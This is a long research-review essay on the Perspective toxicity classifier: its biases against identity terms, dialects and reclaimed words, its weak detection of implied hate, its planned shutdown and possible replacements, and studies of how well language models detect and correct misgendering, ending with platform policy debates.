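Some harmless text gets a high score because it names a group. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, including Perspective. In one experiment, they replaced the name of a majority group in each sentence with that of a minority and left everything else the same. Switching to "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ group.

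The cause is partly statistical. Reichert and colleagues found that 14.9% of comments in the Civil Comments dataset that mention an identity were labeled toxic, compared with 6.8% of those that don't. The odds of a toxic label are therefore about 2.4 times as high for comments that mention an identity. A classifier that learns this association will give a harmless sentence about being gay a higher toxicity score unless the rest of the sentence offsets the increase. The same association may explain why MaRCo deleted the names of groups.

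Jigsaw itself published evidence of this problem in 2018, when Lucas Dixon, then its chief scientist, and colleagues reported that Perspective scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. From a list of 51 identity terms, they picked out those that appeared disproportionately often in toxic training comments. They then added passages from Wikipedia articles that contained these terms, assuming the passages were non-toxic, until the toxic share of each term's uses matched that of the data as a whole. They tested the result by putting different identity terms into the same sentence templates.

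Rieder and Skop acknowledge that this remedy works well for the chosen terms, but people have to choose those terms and may leave out a new or local name for a group. Rebalancing can also increase false alarms. When Reichert and colleagues rebalanced the training data for a simple classifier of their own, the false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 10% for comments mentioning an identity and from 1% to 6% for other comments, although the ratio between the two rates fell.

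Perspective seems to have improved. In the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, two researchers read a sample of the false alarms from each service. Neutral sentences that named an identity made up 6% of Perspective's false alarms, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services. Harmless uses of slurs made up a larger share, at 23%. The researchers also judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms to be hateful, so the audit somewhat overstates Perspective's errors.

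### Dialect and reclaimed words

Dialect can raise a score in the same way. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators. One filter flagged 15.58% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.37% of the same prompts in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. It flagged fewer in Jamaican English than in standard English. Another filter detected less of the toxic content in dialect, so the effect depends on the filter as well as the dialect.

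Sabadin and colleagues summarise the best-known evidence, a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. The bias came partly from the labels. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably written in. A rater who knows the dialect may recognise a word as ordinary or friendly where an outsider reads it as an insult.

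Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because their meaning can depend on who is speaking. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) chose 100 texts for each of three slurs, one against Black people, one against LGBTQIA+ people and one against women. Members of the targeted group said whether they would want a text reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and then if the author did not. Chance and colleagues compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for identity attacks.

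For texts containing the slur against Black people, Perspective's scores differed from what the annotators wanted by an average of 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective gave every text containing this slur at least 0.40. For the other slurs, the two differences were almost equal.

One text was about smoking 20 "fags", meaning cigarettes. Perspective's score was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report the text if its author belonged to the group. CondBERT had misread the same word. The exact differences are uncertain because the study had only six or nine annotators per slur and treated Perspective's scores as accurate probabilities.

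### Implied hatred

Perspective also misses hatred that contains no words it associates with toxicity. The 2025 audit compared the moderation services on four datasets, in each of which half of the texts were hateful or toxic. The table shows the results for Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Dataset | Perspective, false alarms | Perspective, missed | OpenAI, false alarms | OpenAI, missed |
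|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 1.2% | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Social Bias Frames | 21.8% | 55% | 9% | 53.4% |
| HateXplain | 42.3% | 20.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Civil Comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 17.1% | 25.6% |

ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that insult groups indirectly. One ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming a race. Perspective missed three-quarters of these sentences. The other datasets contain text written by people. Social Bias Frames also has much implied prejudice, while HateXplain and Civil Comments are more explicit. Perspective did best on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw has also used to develop and study toxicity classifiers.

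Perspective may detect some hate in a sentence and still give it a low score. On ToxiGen, it usually ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one (its AUC was 0.83), but most of the hateful sentences scored below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also flag more harmless text, and Perspective already flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Its ranking may also be less accurate on HateCheck, where the harmless sentences are closer to hate speech than most of those in ToxiGen.

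The services missed some hateful texts partly because positive words can lower a score. The auditors found that words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" had lowered the scores of these texts. A demeaning sentence about how lucky a group is to receive charity could be missed for this reason. The services also missed insults that referred to a group by an unfamiliar name.

Both errors come from relying on words instead of how they are used. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, the word list caught implied hate mainly when a sentence contained an identity term such as "gay" or "black", but the same terms also caused many of its false alarms. Adding more identity terms would catch more hate but also flag more harmless sentences.

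### Cleaning text with an imperfect score

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that many of the texts that still scored high after detoxification were false alarms. False alarms can make up a larger share of flagged texts even if the classifier gets no worse. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic, and a classifier detects 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 80 toxic texts and 45 harmless ones, so 64% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces the toxic texts to 10, the classifier flags eight of them and about 50 harmless ones. Only 14% of the flagged texts are now toxic, and further efforts to lower the score will mostly remove harmless text.

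The losses may affect some groups more than others, as Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) warned in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. In the 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues cite it as evidence that filtering with Perspective removes a disproportionate amount of African American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed language. They argue that a model trained on what remains will be worse at understanding the people who use such language.

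Later tests suggest that classifiers other than Perspective have the same problem. *SLAyiNG* (2025) collected harmless examples of queer slang and ran two classifiers on them. The filter used to prepare Dolma, a large training corpus, was trained on Jigsaw's comments and flagged 7.81% of the examples. A classifier designed to detect implied hate flagged 31.16%. Classifiers that are better at detecting indirect insults may therefore wrongly flag more in-group speech.

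At the rates in *Not Safe for All*, the first filter would keep about 844 of 1,000 harmless texts in standard American English, but only about 676 of 1,000 in African American English. If a developer trained a model on the remaining texts and tested it with the same filter, the model could improve its score by avoiding African American English.

Rewriting can have a similar effect. A system that generates several candidates and selects the one with the lowest toxicity score may choose a standard English version over one that keeps the writer's dialect. The rewrite would sound less like the writer even if the original contained nothing offensive, and the change would raise the style accuracy score.

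### How one tool came to label, filter and grade

These errors were hard to notice because many researchers relied on Perspective as a tool. In 83 of the papers in the 2026 review, researchers tested it against other classifiers or human labels. In others, they used it to study online discussions (50 papers), filter training text (29) and evaluate language models (61). In the remaining 18, they criticised it.

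Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers used Perspective to label text as toxic or non-toxic, trained classifiers or steering methods on those labels, and then evaluated the results with Perspective or a benchmark it had labelled. RealToxicityPrompts became part of this loop, as did DExperts, a method that steers a language model with an expert and an anti-expert. If Perspective labelled a harmless sentence toxic, a model that learned to avoid such sentences would score better in the evaluation.

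Toxicity scores can also limit what researchers find. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave seven models prompts already scored for toxicity and used Perspective to score the continuations. To find out which words provoke toxic output, they kept only the prompts whose continuations scored at least 0.8. Obscene nouns were among the strongest triggers in this subset. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold favours severe toxicity. It might have excluded prompts that led to politely worded insults.

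Perspective became the standard partly because earlier papers had used it, and using the same tool made results easier to compare, at least in appearance. A detoxification researcher who switched to a better classifier would have had to score every older system again.

### The case for Perspective

Researchers also had good practical reasons to choose Perspective. It was free, usually returned a score in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Research groups could score millions of texts without paying for human ratings or running a model themselves.

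Jigsaw was also more open than most companies that offer moderation software. It published training data, advice on thresholds and some details of how its models worked. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed a standard way to document a model's uses and performance, used Jigsaw's public toxicity model as one of its two examples. The documentation had serious gaps, but it gave critics more to examine than Perspective's competitors did. Hartmann and colleagues warn that Perspective's many documented failures are therefore not evidence that it was worse than other tools.

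Jigsaw published the early evidence about identity terms and ran a public competition to reduce the bias. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, from a machine learning course, explains that Jigsaw had checked the labels and got good results on its test data before users found the false alarms. Both checks could miss the problem because the test data had the same imbalance as the training data.

Jigsaw also advised websites against fully automatic moderation because the models would always make some mistakes. A human moderator can use a score of 0.83 to decide what to read first, and can still approve the comment after reading it. The same score does more damage when a program deletes the comment because of it, or when a researcher counts the comment as toxic without reading it.

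Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tonneau and colleagues that tested classifiers on a representative sample of one day's tweets. Perspective detected hate speech very poorly, but still did better than academic models built for the purpose. A classifier can do very well on a collection in which hate speech is common and badly on ordinary posts, where it is rare. Perspective was a reasonable choice among the tools of its time, but its score was not a good measure of hatred.

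### The closure and the replacements

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool. It is not offering direct help with moving to another service. After that date nobody will be able to score new rewrites with Perspective, so a new system's scores can't be compared on equal terms with the published Perspective scores of MaRCo or XDetox.

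Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results to preserve some of the record. The collection includes records from XDetox. Researchers can use these scores to study Perspective's errors or to see how closely another classifier matches it, but a classifier that matches it closely would also reproduce its errors.

Hartmann and colleagues compare several possible replacements, none of which meets all their requirements.

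| Replacement | Who defines what counts as toxic | What can change | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through its training data | Little, if users keep the same model | Treats swearing as toxic whatever its purpose |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI, in 13 fixed categories | The model behind the service | Users can't be sure of repeating a result |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Whoever writes the policy | The policy and its wording | Results depend on both the model and the policy |

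Detoxify, which covers seven languages, is the most widely used open alternative. It was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

OpenAI's service is free and did better than Perspective on ToxiGen in the 2025 audit, although OpenAI has probably changed the model since. Researchers who depend on it would face the same problem they had with Perspective, which is that a company can alter or withdraw the tool. Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, avoid this because users can download and keep the models.

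Some users may replace specialised classifiers with general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among online forum operators, one participant asks whether to make this switch after the API's closure, and the answer is yes.

### When the definition is a written policy

Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and general language models can take a written policy along with the text and decide whether the text breaks it. A developer who wants a different definition of toxicity can rewrite the policy instead of paying people to relabel thousands of comments.

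The toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of language models as judges, addresses both missed insults and false alarms. It covers coded language, seemingly neutral statements that marginalise a group, and mockery of a group's experiences, all of which can insult without rude words. It also states that academic discussion, quotations for analysis and sincere questions are not toxic in themselves, though they can resemble toxic text.

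A policy can name harms that a general definition of rudeness leaves out, such as misgendering. It can also tell the model to consider who is speaking, who the target is and what was said earlier, if the user supplies this information. The same sentence could then be acceptable from a member of the targeted group and unacceptable from someone outside it. However, to supply this information, the moderation system would need to collect personal details about the people it is meant to protect.

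The smaller Qwen3Guard model flagged about 65% of the sentences that quoted or referred to hate in order to oppose it. It was using its own safety rules, so a policy with a clear exception for such sentences might have helped. But a model can still fail to apply a written exception, or apply "marginalise" too broadly, and only a comparison with human decisions can show how often. Each language needs its own comparison, because the guard models performed poorly in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

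Small changes in wording can also change the scores. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the full instructions and settings of any language model they use as a judge. Otherwise an edited policy could make an unchanged set of texts look more or less toxic than before, as Perspective's silent retraining did.

Jigsaw wrote the definition of toxicity for Perspective, and crowdworkers applied it. When a classifier follows a written policy instead, whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic, and that is often the developer of the system under test. If the developer of a rewriting system uses the same policy to choose rewrites and to grade them, both steps will miss any harm the policy leaves out, as they do when they share a set of labels.

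Hartmann and colleagues want the people affected by moderation to help write the definition, but those people will not always agree. In Chance and colleagues' study, members of the same group often disagreed about the same text. Overall agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the model can output only "toxic" or "not toxic", a policy has to settle such cases. Hartmann and colleagues would prefer a score that shows how divided people are, so that a moderator could tell a disputed comment from one that almost everyone considers toxic.

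## Misgendering

A written policy can forbid misgendering, but whoever applies it must also know which pronouns the person being discussed uses. "She is a fine actor" is correct for a woman who uses "she" but misgenders a trans man who uses "he". A classifier that reads only the sentence gives it the same score in both cases, so it will misclassify one of them at any threshold.

Suppose people write this sentence 100 times, 93 times about someone who uses "she" and seven times about someone who doesn't. A perfectly calibrated classifier would score every copy 0.07. With a threshold above 0.07, it would miss all seven cases of misgendering. With a lower threshold, it would catch all seven but also flag the other 93 sentences. A larger model or more training data wouldn't help, because the input doesn't include whether the person uses "she".

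The argument proves that no score computed from the text alone can detect misgendering in general, but software may still detect it in some cases. Some texts contain the missing fact, for example when they state someone's pronouns and then use different ones. A model may also have learned how a famous person identifies, although that knowledge can go out of date and won't cover most private people. A developer can also give the system facts about the person along with the text, but only an experiment can show how well that works.

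### A survey and a dataset

Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) ran that experiment in *MISGENDERMENDER* after asking people affected by misgendering what they wanted software to do about it. Their 33 respondents were adults in the United States who did not identify with the gender assigned to them at birth or who had changed the gendered words they use for themselves. Twenty-seven were non-binary and only two used "he", so the survey gives little idea of what trans men think.

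Most respondents had encountered misgendering on social media, and about a quarter had encountered it in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text. More than three-quarters wanted software to detect it in all of these places. Fewer wanted automatic correction. About two-thirds wanted it in news, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted it on social media, where slightly more preferred hiding or deleting the post. Some wanted only detection, so they could read the original and judge it themselves.

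Hossain and colleagues therefore tested detection on social media posts, and both detection and correction on text written by language models. They chose 30 public figures by counting Wikipedia links, taking the ten most prominent from each of three groups: non-binary people, trans men and trans women. Each person's profile lists their name, gender identity, pronouns, suitable gendered terms (such as "man" or "actress") and former name, if they have one. Most of this information came from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The researchers gave the tested language models the profiles without the gender identity, which the task didn't require.

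The dataset has 3,790 texts about these people. The researchers collected the X posts and YouTube comments by searching for both current and former names, so these are not a natural sample. The rest came from GPT-4 and two other language models, which the researchers prompted to write sentences that would be hard for software to process, with questions, typos and changes of opinion.

Three crowdworkers read each text alongside the profile and decided whether it misgendered the person, referred to them without misgendering, or was about somebody else. Hossain and colleagues dropped the texts about somebody else. A wrong pronoun, title or gendered noun counted as misgendering unless it described only the person's past. The workers agreed 87.4% of the time. An earlier round had gone badly because workers took "she" to refer to the wrong person, so the researchers discarded those labels and rewrote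 the instructions.

### What Perspective detected

Hossain and colleagues counted a text as flagged if Perspective scored it above 0.75, a threshold they chose after a pilot study of 160 posts. They tried both Perspective's toxicity score and its identity attack score. Recall is the share of misgendering texts that a system flags, and accuracy is the share of all texts that it classifies correctly.

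| Source | Texts | Contain misgendering | Recall, toxicity | Recall, identity attack | Accuracy, toxicity | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts | 1,199 | 6.8% | 2.5% | 43.2% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| YouTube comments | 1,559 | 22.0% | 3.5% | 26.6% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| Model-generated text | 1,032 | 25.5% | 0% | 0% | 74.5% | 74.5% |

On X, the toxicity score detected two of the 81 posts that misgendered someone. Its accuracy was still high, at 91.6%, because most posts contained no misgendering and were correctly left unflagged. A program that never flagged anything would have been correct on 93.2% of the posts.

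Hossain and colleagues found that Perspective detected misgendering only when the text was abusive in some other way. It missed "It's a she!!", a YouTube comment about Chaz Bono, who uses masculine terms. The model-generated sentences were polite and formal, and Perspective flagged none that misgendered someone.

The identity-attack score did better on X, but only 15.7% of the posts it flagged there contained misgendering. It was probably detecting hostility towards trans people, which often accompanies misgendering but can occur without it, as when someone insults a trans woman but still calls her "she".

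A detoxification system graded by such a score is not rewarded for correcting misgendering. If the classifier rates "It's a she!!" as non-toxic, changing "she" to "he" does not improve the style score and can lower similarity, so J favours an unchanged copy. Hossain and colleagues note that the research behind MaRCo, Masker, ParaGeDi and the 2018 translation system did not address misgendering as a form of toxicity.

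### Detection with a profile

The other methods in the test had access to the profile. The simplest was a rule that flagged any text containing a pronoun, gendered word or former name that was wrong for the person. A second rule used coreference software, which identifies words that refer to the same person. It flagged a wrong pronoun or gendered word only if the software linked it to the person's name, but it still flagged every former name. GPT-4 also got the labelling instructions and five worked examples.

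Precision, the second figure in each cell, is the share of flagged texts that really contained misgendering.

| Method | X posts, recall / precision | YouTube comments, recall / precision | Model-generated text, recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 96.3% / 22.7% | 93.9% / 59.2% | 90.5% / 31.6% |
| Coreference rule | 51.9% / 26.6% | 94.4% / 51.2% | 72.2% / 43.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% / 53.5% | 90.6% / 80.5% | 80.6% / 42.7% |

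All three methods found far more misgendering than Perspective's toxicity score did, as expected from the argument about missing information. But detecting misgendering also requires understanding the sentence. The simple rule found 78 of the 81 misgendering posts on X, but it flagged about 340 posts in total, because "he" or "she" often refers to somebody else. It flagged a comment that called Bono "a lovely man with a deep understanding of woman's difficulties". It also missed a misspelled "brother".

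The coreference rule should have avoided the first kind of mistake, but the software often failed to link the right words. On X, the rule lost nearly half of the misgendering posts and gained little precision.

GPT-4 flagged 114 posts on X and was right about 61 of them. Its mistakes were of several kinds:

- It missed the "he" in a post about the actor Ezra Miller, who uses neutral terms, and explained that the post contained no masculine words for Miller.
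- It flagged a post that quoted a sentence about Elliot Page's transition in order to discuss the sentence.
- It treated a question about which changing room Buck Angel should use as a statement that he is a woman.
- It flagged a writer who "used to think of" the rapper Lil Uzi Vert as a "he-man" but no longer did.

The labels for some of these are debatable. A trans man might well find the question about the changing room insulting, but a rule that flags only text that applies a wrong word to him would still pass it.

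The profiles can be wrong too. Those printed with the examples for Page and Angel list feminine terms, but GPT-4's explanations treat both people as using masculine ones, so the printed table probably contains an error. A working system with the same error would flag every correct "he" and, if it could edit, replace it with "she".

### Correcting the text

In the second test, Hossain and colleagues had GPT-4 and a rule-based editor use the profile to correct the model-generated sentences that contained misgendering. Three crowdworkers checked each result.

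| Editor | Misgendering corrected | Made unnecessary edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 4.6% |
| Rule-based | 78.7% | 28.1% |

The rule-based editor swaps each unsuitable word for its counterpart and adjusts the verb if the pronoun changes to or from "they". In one sentence, the writer disagreed with people who think of the model Andreja Pejić as a man. The only error was the use of her former name. The editor replaced the name but also changed "man" to "woman", so the edited sentence denied that she is a woman.

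GPT-4 made fewer such mistakes, but some of them were large. A biography of Page contained a sentence about a missionary born in 1846. GPT-4 changed "she" to "he" and added an invented sentence about one of Page's films.

Replacing single words works better for misgendering than it did for insults. CondBERT had no neutral synonym for "racists", but "she" has an exact counterpart in "he", and the rest of the sentence can usually stay, so the editor only has to know which words to change.

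However, the 97% applies to sentences known to contain misgendering, and GPT-4's prompt stated that they did. If the same model had to find these sentences first, it would detect about 212 of the 263 and correct about 206. It would also send the editor about 280 harmless sentences falsely labeled as misgendering, and the test doesn't show what the editor would do to them. The researchers designed the sentences to be difficult, so ordinary text should produce fewer false alarms.

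### Newer models

GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. More recent studies have measured whether models misgender people in their own writing, which is a different skill from detecting misgendering in other people's.

*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) updates MISGENDERED, a 2023 test. Each item states a person's pronouns and leaves a gap for the model to fill, as in "Aamari was very stoic. [PRONOUN] rarely showed any emotion." In 2023, models given no worked examples averaged 31.0% accuracy for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns, which are recently coined pronouns such as "xe". The table gives some results from July 2025.

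| Model | "he" | "they" | "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with worked examples | 77.9% | 99.7% | 92.6% |

The best models had almost solved the task. DeepSeek did badly, but it did far better after a few examples, so it may partly have misinterpreted what kind of answer the test required. Tang and colleagues suggest that it had been trained on less English, but a model this fluent can certainly use "he". *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found a similar order of difficulty across many models, with "he" and "she" easiest, then "they", then neopronouns. Older and smaller models especially tended to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she".

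Names can still mislead a model even when the text includes the right pronoun. Tang and colleagues also gave models sentences with a name and a pronoun and asked whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. When a typically female name appeared with "he", Claude 4 Sonnet gave the expected answer only 41.7% of the time, compared with 98.2% for GPT-4o. The test relies on inferring gender from a pronoun, which isn't always possible. Page, for example, is a non-binary trans man who uses both "he" and "they".

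### Do the measurements agree?

A model that fills gaps with the correct pronouns may still misgender people when it writes freely. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, tested this by comparing two evaluation methods on six open models and three existing datasets. The first method checks which pronoun the model assigns the highest probability in a fixed sentence. The second has the model continue a text and records the first pronoun it writes. Each dataset had been designed for one method, so they converted it for the other and ran both on matching items.

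The two methods gave different results on 20.2% of the items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". These rates overstate how well the methods agree, because results can also match by chance. If a model gets 90% of items right by both methods, the results will match 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A correlation that allows for this was close to 0 for nearly every model and pronoun on the MISGENDERED items, but moderate, mostly between 0.4 and 0.75, on a dataset of more natural sentences.

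Two of the researchers then read 2,400 of the continuations. Checking the first pronoun was unreliable, because it might refer to another person, or the model might use the right pronoun first and the wrong one later. Some models repeated the name instead of using a pronoun, which the automatic method can't distinguish from using the correct pronoun. Others misgendered people without using a pronoun, for example by writing "Elizabeth is a girl" when the prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his".

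Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a model the way people will use it, which for a detoxification system means giving it whole texts to rewrite. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) did almost exactly this in *ProText*. They had 100 people write 640 short texts about someone identified by a name, job, title or family relationship. In April 2025 they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text as journalism and as humour.

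When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. One text used "they" throughout for a Mrs. Thompson. GPT-4o changed this to "she" in the narration but kept "they" inside a quotation. In another text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband". The rewrite changed this to "her husband", apparently treating Eli as a woman because Eli had a husband.

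GPT-4o had scored 98.2% for "they" in Tang and colleagues' test. The tasks differ because ProText never states anyone's pronouns, but neither do most comments a detoxification system would receive. A rewrite could therefore remove an insult and also misgender its target. The toxicity score would fall, and one changed pronoun would barely affect the similarity score.

Defaulting to "they" can misgender someone who has asked for "he" or "she", as Kotek and colleagues note. They still accept it in their test because none of their texts states a preference. Repeating the person's name is safer but clumsier.

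These studies show clear progress when a model is given a person's pronouns. They don't repeat the MisgenderMender detection test, so they can't show how much current models improve on GPT-4 at detecting misgendering in posts on X.

### Factual error or disrespect

Hossain and colleagues call misgendering both a factual inaccuracy and a toxic act of identity erasure, and criticize research on factual accuracy and toxicity for largely ignoring it. The two descriptions suggest different remedies.

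If a biography calls Page "she", it contains a mistake about him. An editor can correct it by checking a reliable source, without knowing why the mistake happened. GPT-4's correction test is similar to this kind of fact-checking. The approach suits news, reference works and AI-generated text, where readers expect accuracy and respondents most favoured correction.

In the dataset post "John Wayne was a man and Elliot Page is a woman", the writer is deliberately rejecting Page's account of who he is. If software changed "woman" to "man", it would publish under the writer's name a claim the writer meant to deny. MaRCo's rewrite of the complaint about Black neighbours has the same problem. A platform can instead hide the post, label it, warn the writer or leave it up. Several respondents asked for deliberate misgendering to be hidden and for other cases to be corrected.

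However, the harm doesn't depend entirely on intent. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), a paper on software that predicts people's gender, cites evidence that misgendering can damage trans people's mental health. Misgendering a trans man or woman denies that they belong to the gender they identify with, and misgendering a non-binary person erases their gender by forcing them into one of two categories. Software has no intentions, but the paper argues that the software's designers have an active responsibility to prevent such errors.

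An edit can also refer to someone accurately and still fail to respect their wishes. Some respondents wanted neopronouns in LGBTQ+ settings and "they" elsewhere, or wanted corrections in academic citations but not in their job applications. A system that changed a colleague's email about someone to match that person's stored profile could harm them by revealing something they had chosen not to tell their employer.

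It is therefore best to treat misgendering as both, and to choose the remedy based on who wrote the text and what the person referred to has agreed to. In AI-generated text, a developer can correct it as an error without overriding anybody's opinion. In a person's own draft, software can suggest a change, as a grammar checker does. Some respondents asked for this, and Dale and colleagues wanted people to use detoxification in the same way. Once someone has posted a deliberate insult, the remaining decision is about moderation.

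### The cost of the missing facts

A detector needs facts about people's gender, and many respondents worried about the collection of those facts. A database of names, pronouns and former names could out people if it leaked, and a hostile government or employer could use it to find them. GLAAD's *2026 Social Media Safety Index* (2026), a report by an American LGBTQ advocacy group, warns that involuntary outing can lead to violence or prosecution in some places. It asks platforms to collect and infer as little personal data as possible.

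Respondents also doubted that any profile could capture something as fluid as gender. A form with fixed options would misdescribe some people from the start and others later, when their preferences changed. The dataset has the same limitation, since nobody in it uses a neopronoun and the profiles record only what was public when the researchers collected them. Other respondents feared that correcting the text of hostile writers would make those writers look like allies and give trans readers a false sense of safety.

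Another fear was that an overly strict system would remove posts by the people it was meant to protect, who often mention former names and wrong pronouns when they describe their own lives. Toxicity classifiers already tend to flag harmless text that names an identity. Recent action against LGBTQ+ accounts has sustained this fear. The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026) reports a petition after Meta deleted several accounts. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* (2026) cites an advocacy group's count of more than 50 LGBTQ+ accounts suspended in one week of November, apparently without having broken any rules. Neither report connects these actions to rules on misgendering, but they show why some trans people distrust automated enforcement, even of rules they support.

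Hossain and colleagues work only with public figures who have declared their gender, and would require informed consent, opt-outs and secure storage in any future system. This reduces the danger, but it leaves out everyone who doesn't enrol, including people who avoid enrolling because they are at risk.

Chatbot users can state their own pronouns in the conversation, which is simpler than having the developer keep a central register. The best models in Tang and colleagues' test nearly always used the pronouns they had been given. Like a register, though, a stored conversation has to be kept private.

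### Whether platforms should act

The major platforms disagree about whether to prohibit misgendering. The table describes their policies on deliberately misgendering a particular person, mostly according to GLAAD.

| Platform | Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Prohibits it, along with the hostile use of former names | None noted by GLAAD |
| X | Makes such posts less visible | Only where local law requires it, and only after hearing from the target |
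| Facebook, Instagram and Threads | No explicit rule, but a bullying policy protects some people from "claims about" their gender identity | Private adults must report it themselves |
| YouTube | No explicit rule | Gender identity is no longer on the hate speech policy's list of protected characteristics |

X has changed its rule on misgendering several times. Tech Policy Press' *X’s Updated Misgendering and Deadnaming Policy Should Concern All Social Media Users* reports that before Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, it banned targeted misgendering and could suspend accounts that broke the rule. Riley (2024) reports that Musk, who presents himself as a defender of free speech, dropped the ban in April 2023 in response to complaints from users banned for anti-transgender posts. X introduced a weaker rule in March 2024, and its *California Terms of Service Report* explains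 that the company made the change to align with local laws.

X says in *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) that it always consults the target because these cases are complex. This is a practical way to get the missing information, since the target knows the relevant fact and X needs no register. But it puts the work on the person under attack, who may have hundreds of posts to report or may never see them. GLAAD wants X to drop the requirement. That would be easy for public figures, whose pronouns anyone can look up. For private people, moderators would have to guess or consult stored data about gender, which GLAAD wants platforms to minimise.

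The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined the company's policy in a case about two videos, *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*, one showed a woman confronting and misgendering a trans woman in a bathroom, with a caption calling her a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The other showed a trans athlete winning a race. A majority of the board upheld Meta's decision to leave both up. According to GLAAD's summary, the majority reasoned that the posts did not incite violence or discrimination. The Advocate reported that a minority objected because the bullying policy still prohibited targeted misgendering.

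People who want platforms to act against misgendering argue that it is a common form of harassment and that leaving it up also restricts speech. Tech Policy Press quotes an earlier board decision that cited GLAAD on the "chilling effect" of online hate, which leads LGBTQ people to say less for fear of becoming targets. The decision also cited GLAAD on the psychological damage of constant exposure to online hate. GLAAD adds that publishing someone's former name can put them at risk of discrimination or violence.

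Opponents argue that rules against misgendering suppress a view many people sincerely hold. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one comment on the case calls getting someone's gender wrong "an unremarkable everyday event" that isn't hateful in intent, another calls policing it "futile censorship", and a third argues that acknowledging a person's biological sex is not hate speech. Meta gave a related reason in January 2025, when it began allowing users to call LGBTQ people mentally ill. Its policy, quoted in PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025), refers to political and religious discourse.

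The two sides are often talking about different acts. A rule against a campaign of replies that calls one woman "he" every day needn't cover an accidental "he" or a general statement about biological sex. The cases in between are harder, such as a news commentator who calls a trans politician "he" on principle. One side sees this as an opinion about sex and the other sees it as an insult to a person. It can be both, and better detection can't settle which should take priority.

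Detection limits how a platform could enforce its choice. TikTok's rule covers targeted misgendering and X's covers purposeful misgendering, but the labels in MisgenderMender don't record whether the writer meant it. A system trained on them couldn't distinguish a fan's mistake from a harasser's taunt. Even when the task was to find misgendering of any kind, GPT-4 was wrong about nearly half of the X posts it flagged. Newer models may do better, but even GLAAD, which wants stricter rules, recommends that AI systems flag posts for human review rather than remove them automatically.

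## Demeaning reference and implied insult

Whether "she" misgenders someone depends on a fact about that person, but no such fact determines whether a remark belittles them. "For a female, you've got backbone" contains no rude words and sounds like praise, but it implies that women usually lack courage. *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild* (Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave it a toxicity score of only 0.12.

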